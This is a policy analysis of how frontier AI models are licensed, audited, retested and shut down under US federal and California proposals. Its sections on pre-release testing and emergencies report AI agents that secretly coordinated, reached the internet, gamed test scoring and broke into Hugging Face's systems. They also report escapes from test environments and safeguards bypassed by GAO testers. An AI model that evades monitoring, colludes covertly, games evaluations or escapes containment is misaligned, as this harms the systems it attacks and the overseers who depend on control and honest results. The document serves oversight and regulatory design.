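To become an independent verification organisation (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant must submit a plan that lists its tests. The plan must also explain how the applicant would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them, how its methods would keep pace with new models, which subcontractors it would use and what qualifications its staff have. The under secretary of commerce could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to keep risk acceptable.

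That finding is hard to make because evaluators can prove so little about rare harms. A lenient reading of it would make the licence mean very little, but an under secretary who read it strictly might license nobody, and then the deadline for the largest developers to retain an IVO would never arrive.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO would lose its licence for any of these reasons:

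- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan so far that it can't do its job properly.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the bill's standard for acceptable risk.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its other duties under the bill.

An IVO can keep its licence after a bad model if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule gives evaluators a reason to put criticism in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable deficiency, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

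Under the bill, the annual compliance auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details of conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations, which could ban an arrangement like Accenture's or merely require the evaluator to disclose it.

California's AB 1405 is already law, and its independence rules are more specific. Mondaq summarises three. An auditor can't take a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. The last rule covers an engineer who leaves a developer to audit it, but apparently not an auditor who hopes to work for the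 developer later.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the state confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Organisations that want IVO status under SB 813 must also show expertise in assessing AI risks. Once designated, they must report every year on their methods, governance changes and relevant funding. As Mondaq describes them, neither law stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. The November recommendations would go further by requiring a licence that the state could revoke if an auditor lost its independence or expertise.

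### Would the threat of losing a licence work?

The threat of losing a licence is weak if the government revokes licences only after a catastrophe. Suppose a careful evaluator's clients have a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless evaluator's have a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful evaluator has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 90%, so the government could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which evaluator was careful.

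The evaluator's own financial incentives are no better. Suppose it expects to earn $5 million a year from its licence for ten years, making the licence worth about $50 million. If carelessness adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the licence, the expected cost is $250,000 a year. The evaluator still gains if doing less work saves it $1 million a year, or if carelessness keeps a client worth more than $250,000 a year.

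Repeat checks change the result. If the government rechecks one report in ten and detects carelessness half the time, a careless evaluator that writes two reports a year has about a 10% chance of losing its licence each year, an expected annual cost of nearly $5 million. These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them, because a regulator can make checks far more common than catastrophes.

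The FRONTIER Act already contains the necessary power. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and could revoke a licence because a verified model carries too much risk, even if no one has been hurt. But the bill doesn't require random checks or a minimum number of checks, so an under secretary who was short of staff or friendly to the industry might order none.

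Revocation would matter more because the bill removes most other penalties. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's rules could not be liable. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few organisations would assess a model if one mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would provide that protection while still exposing evaluators to some financial loss.

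The regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few alternatives. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four firms to audit most large companies. If only two IVOs could assess biological risks, closing one might leave developers without an evaluator. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which should at least reveal a shortage. A regulator that could impose fines, extra supervision or bans on particular staff could penalise an IVO without closing it.

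### Do mandates produce minimal compliance?

Companies that get an assessment only because the law requires one tend to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that mandates can also make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. A developer that invites METR because it wants to find problems may share awkward documents and act on the results, but it may send every question to its lawyers if the audit is compulsory.

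Bauer-Kahan replies that companies can also volunteer for tests just to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work, which would embarrass evaluators who do superficial assessments.

The Gujarat trial supports both sides. Audits were compulsory for every plant in it, and auditors filed many false reports under the old rules. Audits remained compulsory under the new rules, but the reports became much more accurate and pollution fell. A legislature that requires AI audits but lets developers choose and pay the auditors would repeat the arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

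## When must tests be repeated, and what follows a failure?

A verdict on a model applies to the version evaluators tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. After release, the developer may retrain the model, connect it to new tools, let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. People also find uses and tricks that the evaluators didn't try.

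Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure while attempting hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT product's standing instructions and supporting software. A test result for one set-up may therefore be badly wrong for another.

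Safeguards also fail in products already on sale. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in less than 12 hours of testing on each, they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help with an attack. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time and included too few trials for statistical significance.

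### When to test again

Suppose a model must complete five steps to break into a simulated company network. When it is released on 1 January, it can only write text, so it can't check its work, and it completes each step 65% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes 0.65⁵, or about 12%, of the attacks. The standard allows up to 20%, so the model passes.

On 1 April the developer adds a tool that lets the model run code. The model can now see its errors and try again, so it completes each step 90% of the time and 59% (0.9⁵) of the attacks. That is nearly three times the limit, although the developer hasn't retrained the model. The table compares five rules for when to test again.

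| Rule | When the new test happens | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval of six months | By 1 July | Users have the tool for three months first |
| Substantial modification | Before the tool goes live on 1 April | The developer decides that the change is minor |
| Measured gain in ability | Around 1 April, when a quick test shows the jump | The quick test leaves out the tool |
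| Incident | After an attack comes to light | Someone has already suffered the harm |
| Continuous monitoring | Perhaps within days, if logs show more attempted attacks | The monitor misses them, or customers run the model on their own computers |

The FRONTIER Act would use several of these rules. A licensed verifier would report on each of the largest developers every six months. If it concluded that new information, new abilities or material changes had made an earlier finding invalid, it would have seven days to send an extra report. The under secretary of commerce could order another assessment at any time.

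The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require every frontier developer to report publicly on a substantially modified model. It defines such a modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, adding a feature and releasing the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy. The definition is partly circular, because a developer must know whether a change needs an assessment to know whether the rule applies. The under secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. The definition also seems to leave out further training of a model that only the company's own staff use, since the bill counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it. The six-monthly assessments would cover internal use, but only at the largest developers.

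A rule that requires a new test after a measured gain leaves less room for argument. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or after six months of accumulated improvements. But such a rule has to compare the model with the last fully tested version, because small gains add up. Suppose the developer in the example improves the model in five updates, each raising its success on every step by five percentage points. The share of attacks it completes goes from 12% to 17%, 24%, 33%, 44% and 59%. A rule that requires a new test after a 20-point rise would apply at the third update if it used the last fully tested version for comparison, but would never apply if it used the previous version.

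Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, additional reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. They also want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Under that rule, the January certificate would state that the model can't run code, and it would lapse when the tool was added on 1 April, without anyone having to decide whether the tool was a significant change. The developer would have a good reason to arrange the new test before adding the tool.

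### Does testing before release come too late?

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or the test itself. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

In May and June 2026, AI agents that should have worked separately in OpenAI's training runs found ways to leave each other messages through shared software and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI closed some of the security gaps, which also erased the messages, and resumed its tests of hacking ability. The people leading those tests didn't know about the agents' messages.

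Agents in the new tests soon rebuilt it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

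The design of the test contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead. Training had probably made this worse, because models had sometimes received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. OpenAI also hadn't applied its product safeguards or its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

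The independent evidence is good on what the agents did but weak on why OpenAI missed the warnings. The outside researchers had six days on site and more than a thousand full transcripts, but their scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes.

Other developers have had similar problems. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

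A standard that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's research model. To cover cases like this one, a standard would have to require developers to monitor models during training and assess models that only staff use. It would also have to treat testing for dangerous abilities as a hazard itself, as biologists treat work with pathogens. Testers who switch off a model's safeguards need to replace them with strong isolation and monitoring. Before such a test, someone outside the testing team could check that the isolation works, that the agents have an acceptable way to give up, and that a named person can stop the run.

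### From corrective action to withdrawal

The mildest consequence of a failed test is an order to fix the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days after a verifier's report to describe how it will respond to the recommended fixes. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response is adequate. A developer that didn't respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill itself doesn't require the developer to make the fixes. Later regulations would specify when corrective action becomes mandatory.

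A developer or regulator can also delay a release or restrict access, as OpenAI did with Astra. Restrictions can also come after release, as in June 2026, when the US government directed a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the directive as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable regulatory system.

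Withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls the computers that run it. Once the developer has published the weights, copies stay in circulation whatever a later test finds. The test before publication is the last one that can prevent much harm, so a regulator has reason to make it stricter than the test for a model the developer can switch off.

Courts can also impose consequences. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state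 also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the court order matters more. The case relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. Without a testing standard, the court may have to decide after the event which safeguards OpenAI should have had.

### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, and California's November recommendations would give state officials a similar power. The table draws on the federal bill and on UA.News' account of the California report.

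| | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Imminent catastrophic risk, which a final order must explain in writing; a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Warning | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | The order takes effect immediately |
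| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | Officials lift the order once the danger has passed |
| Challenge | A hearing where the secretary must show "adequate evidence"; courts generally review only after a final order | The developer can go to court and seek a temporary injunction |
| Limits on the order | It may cover all or part of development, release and internal use | The least restrictive measures that would remove the threat |

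Violating a federal order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

One objection to the federal power is that it could be too easy to use. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending". The secretary could suspend a company's main product for up to 45 days without a technical assessment, and courts could intervene during that time only on constitutional grounds. An administration could threaten such an order to punish a company it disliked. The company would have some protection, since it could get a decision within 30 days of asking for a hearing, and the secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

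The power could also be too narrow. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and OpenAI's models obtained only limited private data. To stop a model after a similar event, the secretary would have to find that the model might soon contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. An intelligence agency that saw the danger first would have to persuade the secretary to act.

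Critics of California's plan doubt that a "kill switch" would work. In KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026), Ben Bergen, who studies deception in AI models at UC San Diego, said nobody knows what the term would technically mean for a language model. A model may run in data centres around the world, and it might disable shutdown software that interferes with its task. But a developer can build ways to cut off access to its own model in every data centre at once, though not to copies that other people have downloaded. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would require large developers to show they can shut down their models.

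In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that he feared the bill would stifle innovation and objected that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous. The second objection still applies to any law that covers only the largest developers. A sudden shutdown could also harm hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, which is a good reason for the rule requiring the least restrictive measures.

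Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post for risk managers, argues that both the California and federal proposals leave triggers undefined and controls untested. The controls may be the more urgent problem, because officials would probably be too slow to stop an attack in progress. The agents' activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI connected it to its own models a week later. California alleges, in a complaint not yet proved in court, that another OpenAI model escaped its test environment during training in September, and that the run continued for two hours after the company detected the problem. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A standard could set a similar time limit and require regular drills, so that officials would need emergency orders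 only for companies that refuse to act.

### Turning incidents into tests

Regulators can require new tests after an incident only if they hear about it.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
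| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | 48 hours |

In the Hugging Face case, the definition of an incident would have mattered more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI connected the break-in to its models on 20 July. Counting from that date, a report would have been due on 22 July under California's proposal, 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and 4 August under a 15-day rule, all after the attack. Counting from late May, when staff noticed unauthorised internet access, even a 15-day deadline would have fallen about a month before the attack. SB 53 currently counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it isn't clear that either event would have qualified. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition but doesn't define loss of control.

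Companies may also have reasons to report as little as possible. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. The allegation is unproven, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks. California also uses OpenAI's publications against it, which could make other companies more cautious about what they publish. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar rule for AI developers could protect early reports of minor incidents without excusing serious negligence.

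A report is most useful to other developers if it explains what caused the incident. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review developers' reports. But Congress and the president would get only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028, and an evaluator couldn't design a test from it.

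After the Hugging Face incident, a regulator could have added unauthorised cooperation between agents to the list of harms that every developer must test for. Evaluators could then have built an isolated test with some impossible tasks and a hidden way for agents to communicate, and run it on every model of similar ability. The regulator could have suspended existing verdicts on those models until it had the results. Evaluators would have needed to keep the details private so that the test didn't leak into training data.
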